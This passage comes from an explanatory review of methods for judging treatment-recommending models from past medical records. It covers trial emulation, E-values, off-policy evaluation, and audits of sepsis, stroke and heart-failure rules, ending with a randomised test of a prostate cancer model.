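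A trial and its emulation can meet both conditions and still show little agreement. Tan and colleagues list a cancer trial with a hazard ratio of 0.61 and an emulation with a hazard ratio of 1.11. These estimates point in opposite directions, but they count as agreeing because neither is statistically significant and the trial's interval, 0.33 to 1.11, extends to the emulation's estimate.

### Why close emulations do better

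Immortal time bias is one likely reason. Kumar and colleagues counted survival from diagnosis, and nearly half of their trials tested adding drugs to surgery or radiotherapy, so patients had to live long enough to receive the extra treatment. But they found no clear pattern when they checked whether agreement was worse for trials in which one treatment took longer than the other, so this bias is probably not the whole explanation.

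The results also depend on what the data record. The National Cancer Database doesn't name the drugs in a patient's chemotherapy, so Kumar and colleagues could not include trials that compared one drug with another. It also doesn't record performance status (how well patients cope with daily life), so they could not adjust for it. Huang and colleagues found that cancer emulations could reproduce only 228 of 568 eligibility criteria. Emulations that agreed with their trial on both measures had reproduced a median of 80% of its criteria, compared with 52% for the rest.

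How well adjustment works may depend most on the type of comparison. In 71% of Wang and colleagues' pairs, the emulation had a good match for the trial's comparison treatment, typically the same drug or a similar one. A doctor choosing between two similar drugs may have only weak reasons for preferring one, and those reasons may have little to do with how ill the patient is, whereas a doctor deciding whether to operate usually considers whether the patient would survive the operation. Hansford and colleagues also note that confounding by indication may be worse when the alternative is no treatment. An evaluator can therefore trust an adjusted comparison of two similar drugs more than one of surgery and no surgery, although whether to operate is often the most important decision in cancer.

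A sound emulation can disagree with a trial because the two include different patients. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* cites evidence that patients in routine care live a median of six months less than patients in trials of the same cancer treatments. Eligibility rules explain only part of this gap, and doctors may also prefer to enrol younger, healthier patients. If a treatment works less well in frail people, the trial and the analysis of routine records should produce different estimates of its effect.

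These tests also concern average effects, while a model that recommends treatments has to predict which patients will benefit. An adjusted analysis could match a trial's average effect and still be wrong about the effect in frail patients, and few trials are large enough to check this.

### What the Swedish emulation found

Voelskow and colleagues consider their emulation successful because it reached the same conclusion as the trials, that trastuzumab helps. The details are less reassuring.

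| After five years | Trials, with and without trastuzumab | Sweden, with and without trastuzumab | Hazard ratio in the trials | Risk ratio in Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive without recurrence or new cancer | 92.0% and 84.5% | 74.7% and 53.5% | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Alive | 96.3% and 94.5% | 90.7% and 67.5% | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The two ratios are close for survival without recurrence or new cancer but far apart for overall survival. The Swedish figures imply that trastuzumab saves 23 lives per 100 women within five years, compared with about two in the trials.

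Most of this difference comes from the women who went without the drug. Survival in Sweden was about 6 percentage points lower than in the trials among women who received trastuzumab, and 27 points lower among those who didn't. The Swedish women were diagnosed between 2008 and 2015, after the trials had shown that trastuzumab works, so a woman who didn't receive it may well have been too frail for it. The registers do not record frailty directly.

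Voelskow and colleagues doubt that this possibility explains the result, because few women died of anything other than breast cancer. They also point out that some women in the trials' chemotherapy group may have switched to trastuzumab, which would have made the drug look less effective there. Both points are reasonable, but trastuzumab should save lives mainly by preventing the cancer from coming back. The estimated reduction in distant recurrences was only 7 percentage points, less than a third of the estimated reduction in deaths. Missing records of recurrences could explain some of that mismatch, and so could women dying before anyone recorded a recurrence.

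An evaluator who used the Swedish estimates to judge a model would rightly credit it for recommending trastuzumab to a typical patient. The evaluator would also credit it for recommending the drug to a woman with a weak heart, for whom a gain of 23 points would justify the risk but a gain of two might not.

### E-values and negative controls

An *E-value* measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

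E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If the risk ratio (RR) is below 1, the researcher uses 1/RR instead. After adjustment for the recorded characteristics, the confounder would need a risk ratio of at least E with both the treatment and the outcome, or a weaker association with one and a stronger association with the other.

In the clinic without data on fitness, the apparent survival ratio is 72/54 = 1.33, which gives an E-value of exactly 2. Fitness is more than strong enough to explain this ratio, because fit patients are four times as common among those on A as among those on B, and on A they are twice as likely to survive as frail patients.

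Only four of the 54 cancer emulations in Tan and colleagues' review reported an E-value. An E-value is easy to calculate, but interpreting it requires judging whether a confounder of that strength is plausible. A result with a larger E-value also isn't necessarily more accurate. In the Swedish study, the E-value works out at 3.1 for survival without recurrence or new cancer and 6.4 for overall survival, yet the overall survival result is the one that differs from the trial results.

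A *negative control* is an outcome that the treatment should not affect. If treated patients also do better on that outcome, the groups probably differed before treatment. Voelskow and colleagues used new cancers outside the breast as a negative control, because trastuzumab is not expected to prevent them. They describe the result as null and take it as a sign that confounding did not affect the cancer outcomes.

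That reading is generous, because the risk ratio for other new cancers was 0.39 (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.00), so women on trastuzumab appeared to have less than half the risk of women not given it. With about 25 such cancers in total, the difference could be due to chance, but it could also arise if the women not given trastuzumab were less healthy. Even a clear finding of no difference would have had limited meaning, because a weak heart could keep a woman from getting trastuzumab and shorten her life without making another cancer any more likely.

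Researchers can also repeat an analysis with different reasonable choices, such as other definitions of the treatment or other statistical models. Doutreligne and colleagues call this a vibration analysis. It reveals results that depend on one arbitrary decision, but if every version lacks data on frailty, they can all produce similar wrong results.

### Using doctors' preferences

An *instrumental variable* affects which treatment a patient gets but has no other connection with the outcome. It makes it possible to estimate the treatment's effect even when confounders are missing from the records. A common choice is the doctor's preference, since two doctors may treat the same patient differently. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's comparison of emergency department shifts, described in the previous section, used the same idea.

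Suppose two oncologists see similar patients. One gives chemotherapy to 70% of them and the other to 50%, and two-year survival is 62% and 60%. Chemotherapy for an extra 20 patients in every 100 goes with two extra survivors, so the estimated effect is:

(62% − 60%) / (70% − 50%) = 10 percentage points

The calculation never compares treated patients with untreated ones, so it isn't biased by each doctor giving chemotherapy to the fitter patients. But it can be wrong if the doctors' patients differ, for example because colleagues refer the frailest people to one of them. It can also be wrong if the doctor who prescribes more chemotherapy is better at managing infections, which would explain some of the extra survivors. Because the formula divides by a small number, it magnifies modest errors. If one more patient in 100 survived under the first doctor for a reason other than chemotherapy,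 the estimate would rise from 10 points to 15.

The result also applies only to borderline patients, whose treatment depends on which doctor they see. It doesn't cover patients to whom both oncologists would give chemotherapy, or those to whom neither would. This limitation matters less for judging a model, because borderline cases are the ones in which advice could change the decision. But an evaluator usually can't tell which individual patients are borderline, so the estimate can't be used to mark the model's answers one by one.

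### Finding confounders in clinical notes

A more direct solution is to look for the missing confounders in doctors' notes, which often describe frailty and other reasons for a decision even when the database has no field for them. The Stanford prostate cancer research described earlier took this approach. *Uncovering interpretable potential confounders in electronic medical records* (Zeng, Gensheimer and colleagues, 2022) gives the details.

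The researchers counted how often common terms appeared in each patient's notes. One model used the terms and the standard data fields to predict which treatment a patient received, and another used them to predict survival. Terms that helped with both predictions became candidates for adjustment. They then compared hazard ratios with and without these terms, using trials as a guide to the true effect. A ratio above 1 means that surgical patients died at a higher rate.

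| Comparison | Standard data fields | Plus terms from the notes | Trial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, surgery or radiotherapy | 2.51 | 1.54 | No significant difference |
| Prostate cancer, surgery or monitoring | 2.71 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Early lung cancer, surgery or radiotherapy | 0.39 | 0.54 | Slightly favours radiotherapy |

All three estimates moved towards the trial results. The prostate estimates improved most, because of the bladder cancer terms mentioned earlier. Surgeons had removed some of the men's bladders and prostates together to treat bladder cancer, and a pathologist then found a prostate tumour by chance. These men never faced a choice between surgery and radiotherapy for prostate cancer. A target trial's eligibility criteria would have excluded them, so the notes mainly helped to find a design error that careful planning could have prevented.

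The lung cancer result is closer to the usual problem, because surgeons tend to operate on patients who are otherwise healthy. Adjusting for terms in the notes such as "severe", which often described other lung diseases, narrowed the gap in survival, but surgical patients still died at about half the rate of radiotherapy patients. The trial evidence comes from only 58 patients, but Zeng and colleagues report that clinicians also consider the two treatments roughly equal. Differences in fitness that the notes did not record could therefore explain much of the remaining gap.

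Counting words can also cause errors. "Resident" can mean a junior doctor or someone who lives in a nursing home, and a simple count treats "chest pain" and "unclear if the patient has chest pain" alike. "Sponge" probably came from descriptions of surgical preparation, so it may be a consequence of having surgery rather than a reason for choosing it, and adjusting for a consequence of treatment can introduce new bias. Newer language models can take context into account, which should reduce these mistakes, but they cannot recover a reason that the doctor never wrote down.

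## How can a model's whole treatment rule be valued from past records?

A model that recommends treatments seldom recommends the same one for everyone, so even a perfect estimate of a drug's average effect doesn't show how patients would do if doctors followed the model. An evaluator needs the value of the model's treatment rule, which is the average outcome if every patient received what the rule recommends. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating this value from the records of patients whom clinicians treated according to their own judgement.

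### Weighting the patients who match

The simplest method is *importance sampling*. The evaluator keeps the patients whose treatment matched the rule and weights them so that they also represent the rest. For a single decision, this is the propensity weighting from the previous section.

In the original version of the invented clinic, the best rule gives drug A to fit patients and B to frail ones. In the records, 400 fit patients got A and 400 frail patients got B, as the rule recommends. Each had an 80% chance of getting that drug, so each counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. The 320 fit survivors count as 400 and the 200 frail survivors count as 250, which gives 650 survivors out of 1,000, or 65%.

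For the rule "A for everyone", the calculation is the one in the previous section, where the 400 fit patients on A counted as 1.25 each, the 100 frail ones counted as 5 each, and the estimate was 60%. Both estimates equal the true values.

The second estimate is less precise because it leans heavily on those 100 frail patients. The *effective sample size* measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision as the weighted ones:

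effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the weight of patient *i*. For the best rule, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,250 = 800. For "A for everyone", the weights also add up to 1,000 but their squares add up to 3,125, so the effective sample size is 320.

| Rule | Patients who match | Estimated survival | Effective sample size |
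|---|---|---|---|
| A for fit, B for frail (best rule) | 800 | 65% | 800 |
| A for everyone | 500 | 60% | 320 |
| B for everyone | 500 | 60% | 320 |
| B for fit, A for frail (worst rule) | 200 | 55% | 200 |

With real patients, chance could put the estimate off by up to about 3 percentage points in either direction for the best rule, 5 for "A for everyone" and 7 for the worst rule. The records provide less information about a rule the more it departs from what clinicians already do, which is a problem because a model that only repeats current practice is hardly worth buying.

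### Why matches run out

Doctors in intensive care adjust treatment every few hours, so a patient's record is a history of many decisions. The weight for a history multiplies the ratios for all its steps:

w = product over steps *t* of (probability that the rule chooses the recorded treatment at *t*) / (probability that clinicians choose it at *t*)

The estimated value is the average of each patient's weight times her outcome. If the rule names a single treatment at each decision, the numerator of each ratio is either 1 or 0, so one treatment that differs from the rule's choice reduces the weight of the patient's whole history to zero.

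Suppose clinicians give the treatment the rule would choose 80% of the time at each step, independently of earlier steps. After ten steps, about 11% of histories (0.8¹⁰) still match the rule, so 107 of 1,000 patients remain and each counts as about nine. After 20 steps, about 12 patients remain and each counts as 87. One death among those 12 would lower the estimated survival rate by more than 8 percentage points.

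*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of possible outcomes and makes it steadier, but adds some bias. It can't make up for a shortage of matching patients. If only one history matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

### Predicting outcomes step by step

*Fitted Q-evaluation*, which doesn't need complete matches, estimates a function Q(*s*, *a*), the expected outcome for a patient in state *s* who receives treatment *a* now and whatever the rule recommends afterwards. At the last decision, Q is an ordinary prediction of the outcome. The evaluator then works backwards, using the predictions for each step to calculate those for the step before.

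Suppose clinicians make two treatment decisions, one on each of two days. When treated as the rule recommends on day two, 90% of stable patients and 50% of unstable ones survive. If 70% of patients who get fluids on day one are stable the next day, then the value of giving fluids on day one is (0.7 × 90%) + (0.3 × 50%) = 78%. The day-two figures can come from different patients than the day-one figure, which makes much more of the data useful.

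However, the method assumes that the state contains everything in a patient's history that affects what happens next, and that the chosen type of model can represent the true Q. If hardly any similar patients received a treatment, the model extrapolates, and the evaluator cannot tell this from the resulting number.

Fitted Q-evaluation is different from the *direct Q-values* that a learning algorithm produces while it searches for the best rule, though the two are easy to confuse. Direct Q-values tend to be too high because the search favours treatments whose values the algorithm has overestimated by chance. For example, if ten treatments all gave 50% survival and each had been tried on 20 patients, the highest survival rate observed among them would typically be about 67%. Fitted Q-evaluation fits a new function after the rule is fixed, so it doesn't choose the highest estimated value at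 every step.

Doubly robust estimation also extends to many decisions. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the formula. If the only outcome comes at the end, it reduces to:

estimate from step *t* = V(sₜ) + ρₜ × (estimate from step *t*+1 − Q(sₜ, aₜ))

V is the predicted outcome if the patient gets the treatment the rule recommends, Q is the predicted outcome for the treatment she actually got, and ρ is the ratio of probabilities for that step. After the last step, the patient's actual outcome replaces the next estimate. If her treatment matched the recommendation, the formula corrects the prediction by its error, weighted by ρ. Otherwise, ρ is zero and the prediction is unchanged.

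As with a single decision, only one of the two models needs to be right. But the correction multiplies ratios over many steps, so it becomes erratic when few histories match the rule. All of these methods also need overlap and complete data on confounders at every decision, which is much harder to achieve than for a single decision.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to value a learned rule in this way concerns sepsis. Patients with sepsis often need intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and doctors disagree about how much of each to give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that recommends doses of both. It uses reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning that looks for the sequence of decisions with the highest total reward.

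A later study of the system, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, outlines how it works. The developers split the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston into four-hour blocks. For each block, the system assigns the patient to one of 750 states, which are clusters of patients with similar measurements, and suggests a dose of fluids and a dose of vasopressors. Each has five dose levels, making 25 possible combinations. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died.

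Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI Clinician's treatment rule from different clusterings and picked the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Weighted importance sampling gave the rule a value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Deaths were least common among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. The rule recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors used them 17% of the time.

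The researchers called for clinical trials, but the public announcement made a stronger claim. Wighton reported in an Imperial College London article, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system "was found to predict the best treatment strategy for patients".

### What can go wrong with a learned sepsis rule

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed how little such estimates can establish in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote the paper. The team trained rules similar to the AI Clinician on data from 19,275 sepsis patients in the same Boston database, with the same four-hour blocks and 25 treatment options, but didn't test the AI Clinician itself.

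The learned rules tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm associated aggressive treatment with death. It had almost no data on similar patients who went untreated, and it rated the untried option as better. In another experiment, ventilation was the only treatment the rule could recommend, and it did so noticeably more often than doctors. The rule had identified patients who needed more care, but it had no other treatment to select. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the options.

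The recommendations also depended on an arbitrary step, the grouping of patients' measurements into clusters. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the measurements into 100 clusters, learned a rule, and repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The repeats recommended the same treatment as the first run only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first run fell to 14%. At most one of two conflicting rules can be optimal, unless the treatments they disagree on are equally good.

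According to Riachi and colleagues, the AI Clinician's developers built 500 versions of it in response to this problem. Yet picking the version with the largest of 500 lower limits risks the same upward bias as picking the best-looking of ten treatments. Testing on data from other hospitals was a sensible protection against that bias, but not against confounders missing from both databases.

As the arithmetic suggests, matching histories were scarce, and only about 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero under the learned rule. Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size, although the formula given earlier would give a lower figure if the weights were unequal. The matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives the doctors and the rule fewer chances to disagree.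 Even a rule that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for each state matched only 167 patients.

The estimates behaved accordingly:

- Without weight normalisation, they were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100.
- An estimate from a model of how patients' states change came out at about 70. On the scale used, which discounts later outcomes, a rule under which nobody died would be worth only about 50 for stays of average length.
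- Under one weighted method, never treating anyone appeared to be the best rule of all. The only histories that matched it belonged to patients who had needed neither fluids nor vasopressors, and most of those patients were less ill to begin with.

The comparison of doses was no more reliable. When the researchers plotted deaths against the gap between the recommended and the actual dose, the curve was U-shaped with the fewest deaths at zero, much like the AI Clinician's result. But they got similar curves for a rule that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so a rule that mostly recommends small doses will look good on this plot regardless of its merits. The plot makes the same comparison of matched and unmatched patients as before, but with doses instead of drugs. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis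 Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still presented this kind of plot four years later.

Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers who use these records to examine the weights, ask clinicians whether the recommendations make sense, and consider only rules that stay close to current practice. They also suggest rules that offer several treatments with different probabilities, so that fewer histories have a weight of zero and the doctor makes the final choice.

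### Later audits of sepsis rules

Later work found that the length of the time blocks matters too. According to *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025), Jeter and colleagues objected in 2019 that four-hour blocks can hide rapid changes in a patient's condition, and Lu and colleagues found in 2021 that one-hour blocks led to a significantly different rule.

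Sun and Tang compared time blocks of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive care stays. Shorter blocks describe the patient better but add decisions, so the recorded treatments stop matching the rule sooner. During model selection, the effective sample size never rose above about 80 with one-hour blocks, but reached more than 350 with eight-hour blocks.

The rules with the highest estimated values also tended to have the smallest effective samples. With survival scored as 100 and death as 0, the doctors' own practice scored 94.09. One learned rule scored 96.88 in the final test, but its effective sample size was only 2.19. A rule learned and tested with the usual four-hour blocks scored 94.92, with a much larger effective sample of 162. Its confidence interval ran from 92.5 to 96.7, so the rule could be slightly better or slightly worse than the doctors. An evaluator who ranked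 these rules by estimated value alone would have chosen the one with the least evidence.

Researchers still use these estimates. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) includes one for the AI advice given to critical care doctors in its experiment, which the next section covers with the randomised evidence. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a recent review of sepsis therapy, calls for causal scrutiny and prospective evaluation of learned rules before hospitals adopt them.

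### A gain that vanished in a Korean stroke registry

The most detailed recent audit is a stroke study, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026). It used a registry of 129,033 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals, and its main analysis covered the 44,894 admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. The learned rule chose among six options early in the hospital stay and again at discharge. The options were clot-preventing drugs, with or without a statin, or no such drugs.

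The outcome was disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divided the score by six, reversed it so that higher is better, and added a penalty for death and a small bonus for near-complete recovery. A difference of 0.167 therefore corresponds to about one point on the Rankin scale, the smallest change that Rhee treats as clinically important.

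Fitted Q-evaluation initially scored the learned rule 0.0069 higher than the doctors. The advantage grew to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when the score also penalised worsening in the first 72 hours. That is only about 6% of a clinically important change, but a researcher could easily have published it as evidence that the AI outperforms doctors.

Rhee suspected that the score was measuring how ill patients had been on arrival. A separate model predicted each patient's disability from 743 characteristics, excluding treatment, and explained 70% of the variation. Rhee subtracted this prediction from the actual result, so a patient counted as a success only if she did better than predicted. A patient with a predicted disability score of 4 who ends at 3 counts as a better result than one with a predicted score of 1 who ends at 2.

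| How Rhee scored the outcome | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month disability, usual score | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Expected disability subtracted, no worsening penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Expected disability subtracted, raw worsening penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
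| Expected disability and expected worsening both subtracted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| One-year disability (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| One-year disability, expected disability subtracted | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

Removing prognosis from both parts of the score reduced the gain from 0.0101 to 0.0025 (p = 0.291), which is compatible with no gain. Depending on the score used, the same registry could support a claim that the AI is significantly better than doctors, no different, or significantly worse.

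Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. Sicker patients get different treatments and end up more disabled, and the evaluation wrongly counts part of that pattern as an effect of the treatment. In principle, subtracting a prediction made before treatment should lower the value of two rules by the same amount and leave the gap between them unchanged. Riachi and colleagues describe a family of adjustments to a reward that likewise cannot change which rule is best. The estimated gap did change, which suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had not fully adjusted for severity, even though severity was in the data.

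The three-month comparison is harder to interpret because other things changed too. The corrected score omits the extra penalty for death and the bonus for recovery, and Rhee relearned the rule for each score. At one year, the two final scores differ only in what Rhee subtracted from the disability score, and the gain disappeared completely.

Rhee also tried methods that don't involve reinforcement learning. One compared predicted disability with and without a statin, and the estimated benefit shrank by 75% once prognosis was removed. Another counted second strokes caused by a blocked artery, and there was no significant reduction for any of the treatments compared.

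### Warning signs, and one that failed

Two of the usual diagnostics showed a clear problem. The effective sample size for the original rule was 93.6 patients out of 44,894, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was close to a million billion. Most of the drop in effective sample size came from one option, an anticoagulant without a statin. Doctors prescribed it to 2.5% of patients, but the learned rule recommended it far more often to people with an irregular heartbeat.

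Direct Q-values were also unreliable. Across about 450 training runs, they overstated the gain by 5 to 131 times compared with fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee cites earlier work by Tang and Wiens in which fitted Q-evaluation's ranking of rules had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking, compared with less than 0.3 for direct Q-values.

By contrast, the gain of 0.0101 had a reassuring E-value of 18.37, which would normally mean that only an extremely strong unrecorded confounder could explain it away. But the confounder here was severity, which the registry did record, and an E-value doesn't test for a recorded confounder that enters the evaluation through the outcome score.

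The E-value of 18.37 is also doubtful because of how it was calculated. The formula needs a risk ratio, and Rhee obtained one by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential. This turned a gain of about 0.06 points on a six-point scale into a risk ratio of about 9.4. The result mostly reflects how precise the estimate seemed to be, and the E-value rises to 302 under a different assumption about precision. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard. The case therefore illustrates what E-values leave out, but it is a poor guide to how large they usually are.

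From this experience, Rhee drew up a six-step checklist:

1. Report fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on direct Q-values alone if they are at least twice as high.
2. Check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients before using importance sampling.
3. Calculate an E-value, but treat a high one as necessary rather than sufficient.
4. Remove baseline prognosis from the outcome score and see whether the gain survives.
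5. Repeat the analysis with methods that don't use reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether the results are stable across subgroups, and treat any differences as ideas for a trial.

The AI Clinician paper and two more recent papers, on sepsis and coronary artery disease, didn't report the first step or any of the last three. Their conclusions may still be right, and the AI Clinician paper came out before the main guidance on such evaluations appeared in a medical journal. The fourth step is the most useful addition because fitted Q-evaluation passed the first step in the stroke study and still produced the false alarm.

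The checklist comes from one registry, and nobody has validated it elsewhere. Rhee, the sole author, works for JLK, a medical AI company, although a negative result about an AI rule seems unlikely to be marketing. Subtracting prognosis may also remove some of the real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate. Correcting for that would raise the gain calculated without the worsening penalty from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, still less than 3% of a clinically important change.

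The AI had little room to improve on the care given in this setting. The specialist hospitals mostly followed guidelines, and 98.3% of the recorded patient characteristics were practically identical from one decision to the next, so optimising the two decisions as a sequence could gain little. A learned rule might do better where care varies more and patients' conditions change from hour to hour.

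### Rules that can defer

Gutman and colleagues avoid several of these difficulties by limiting their framework to one decision at a well-defined moment, with few options and no clear guideline. In such cases clinicians tend to treat similar patients differently, which provides overlap. Because there is only one decision, the number of patients whose treatment matches the model's rule doesn't shrink over a long sequence.

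The system can also defer, as mentioned earlier. It does so in two situations:

- Nearly all similar patients received the same treatment, so the records contain little about the alternative.
- The range of plausible treatment effects includes zero, so either option could be better. This range can allow for chance and for a chosen amount of unrecorded confounding.

A deferred patient gets whatever her doctor would have chosen anyway, so her recorded outcome counts towards the value of the rule:

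value = (share with a recommendation × their estimated average outcome under it) + (share deferred × their recorded average outcome)

In the invented clinic, suppose a model recommends B for frail patients and leaves the choice for fit patients to their doctors. On B, 50% of frail patients would survive, and 78% of fit patients survive under their doctors' choices. The rule's value is (0.5 × 50%) + (0.5 × 78%) = 64%, compared with 63% for current practice and 65% for the best rule. It achieves half of the possible improvement even though it makes no recommendation for fit patients.

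A good rule must beat current practice, but Gutman and colleagues also compare it with simpler alternatives. These include giving everyone the same treatment, assigning treatments at random in the usual proportions, and giving each patient what doctors most often give to similar people. If the last of these performed best, the hospital would gain most from making its doctors more consistent.

The framework was tested on patients hospitalized with heart failure whose kidneys had begun to fail. Diuretics relieve the heart by removing fluid but can strain the kidneys, and there is no clear guideline on whether to reduce the dose. The data covered 2,157 hospital stays, with 530 set aside for testing. The outcome was how far creatinine, a marker of kidney function, had returned to its level on admission, with 100% meaning a full return. The table gives doubly robust estimates for rules that defer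 only when overlap is poor.

| Rule | Estimated recovery of kidney function |
|---|---|
| Best of six learned rules (ridge regression) | 45.8% |
| Second-best learned rule (XGBoost, a decision-tree method) | 40.9% |
| Reduce the dose for everyone | 37.6% |
| What doctors most often do for similar patients | 26.4% |
| Doctors' actual decisions | 22.1% |
| Worst of six learned rules (BART, another tree method) | 20.2% |
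| Maintain or increase the dose for everyone | 13.4% |

The top rule's estimated recovery was 45.8%, twice that of current practice, and it was higher than the doctors' in 9,972 of 10,000 random resamplings of the test data. It was higher than that of a much cruder rule, reducing everyone's dose, in only 8,058 resamplings, which isn't conclusive. The 45.8% is also probably somewhat too high, because it was the highest of six estimates from the same test patients. A hospital that had compared the top rule only with the doctors would have credited personalised advice with a gain that reducing everyone's dose might also achieve.

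Kidney function is only half of the dilemma, and Gutman and colleagues also looked at readmission for heart failure within 30 days. On that outcome, reducing everyone's dose did worse than current care, and the ridge rule did about as badly. The XGBoost rule did better than current care on both outcomes, so it may be the better choice despite its lower score in the table. But patients who died could not be readmitted, which may distort the readmission comparison.

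The team spent months with the hospital's clinicians identifying the reasons for their decisions, and included about 200 patient characteristics. That makes missing confounders less likely than in a registry study, but it doesn't rule them out. Some reasons appear only in written notes. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (Arno and Demeester, 2025) proposes that experts mark such reasons in the training records so that the learning method can adjust for them. On real hospital data, this method and the alternatives selected substantially different patients for treatment.

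### Valuing a rule in cancer care

The breast cancer study described earlier, *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction*, is an example of off-policy evaluation. Its weighting of matched patients amounts to importance sampling for a single decision.

Cancer treatment suits the method better than intensive care does in one respect, because it involves fewer decisions. If a rule and the doctors agree 60% of the time on each of three successive courses of treatment, about 22% of histories match throughout. A registry such as SEER can't be used to evaluate a rule across all three courses, because it records only the first.

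Lack of overlap is a bigger obstacle where doctors follow firm guidelines. If nearly all fit patients with a certain cancer receive chemotherapy, the estimated value of a rule that spares some of them depends on the few who went without it, probably for a reason such as a weak heart. If the database doesn't record that reason, the large weights on these patients also magnify its effect on the estimate.

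## What can randomised data settle that past records cannot?

When a database leaves out doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment, no weighting scheme can restore them. A randomised trial avoids this problem because treatments are assigned by chance. An evaluator can run a model on the pre-treatment data from a finished trial and select the patients whose assigned treatment matches the model's recommendation. If a fair coin toss decided between two treatments, these patients are a random sample of everyone in the trial, so their average outcome is an unbiased estimate of what the average would have been if everyone had been treated as the model recommends.

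Suppose the invented clinic had tossed a coin to decide whether each of its 1,000 patients got drug A. The drug would go to 250 fit patients, of whom 200 survive, and 250 frail ones, of whom 100 survive. These 500 are the patients whose treatment matches the rule "A for everyone", and 60% of them survive. That is the rule's true value, whereas the estimate from the clinic's ordinary records was 72%.

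| Rule | Matched patients who survive, doctors' choices | Matched patients who survive, coin toss | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for fit, B for frail (best rule) | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| A for everyone | 72% | 60% | 60% |
| B for everyone | 54% | 60% | 60% |
| B for fit, A for frail (worst rule) | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Emulated trials use statistical adjustment to try to make the treatment groups in past records comparable. In a randomised trial, the designers set each patient's propensity score, which is the probability of receiving a given treatment, so evaluators don't have to estimate it. For example, if the designers randomly assign treatment A to two patients in three, evaluators use those known probabilities to weight the patients.

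The evaluator has to match on the treatment the trial assigned. Matching on what patients ended up taking would bring confounding back, because frail patients may be more likely to stop taking a harsh drug. The model must also be finalised before the test, or it may have learned the trial's chance results.

Estimates from randomised data still vary by chance. With 1,000 patients, the estimated advantage of the best rule over "A for everyone" would typically have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, and the true advantage is only 5 points. Matches also remain scarce over long sequences of decisions. If a trial assigned treatment by coin toss at each of ten decisions, only about one patient in 1,000 would match a given rule throughout.

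### A prostate cancer model tested on an old trial

Many men whose prostate cancer has not spread have radiotherapy. Adding hormone therapy, which suppresses testosterone, makes later spread less likely, but it can cause hot flushes, loss of libido and muscle, and weaker bones. Most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases. *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt, Tang and colleagues, 2023) set out to identify the men who benefit from the extra treatment.

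In the first stage of training their model, a neural network learned to recognise patterns in more than 2.5 million small patches of biopsy images from four trials, without any data on outcomes. In the second stage, another network combined the image patterns with clinical data from 2,024 men to predict how much hormone therapy would reduce each man's risk of distant metastasis. The men who had received hormone therapy came from one trial and those who hadn't came from another, so the second stage did not use a randomised comparison, and the model could have learned differences between the trials instead of the effect of the drugs.

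The final test guards against that because the researchers finalised the model before applying it to a fifth trial, RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy alone or with four months of hormone therapy. Two statisticians described in the paper as independent ran the test, but the author list shows both worked for Artera, the company behind the model. Biopsy slides were available for 1,594 men, who were followed for a median of 14.9 years.

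| Model's prediction | Men | Metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to benefit | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.63) |
| Little or no benefit | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43) |

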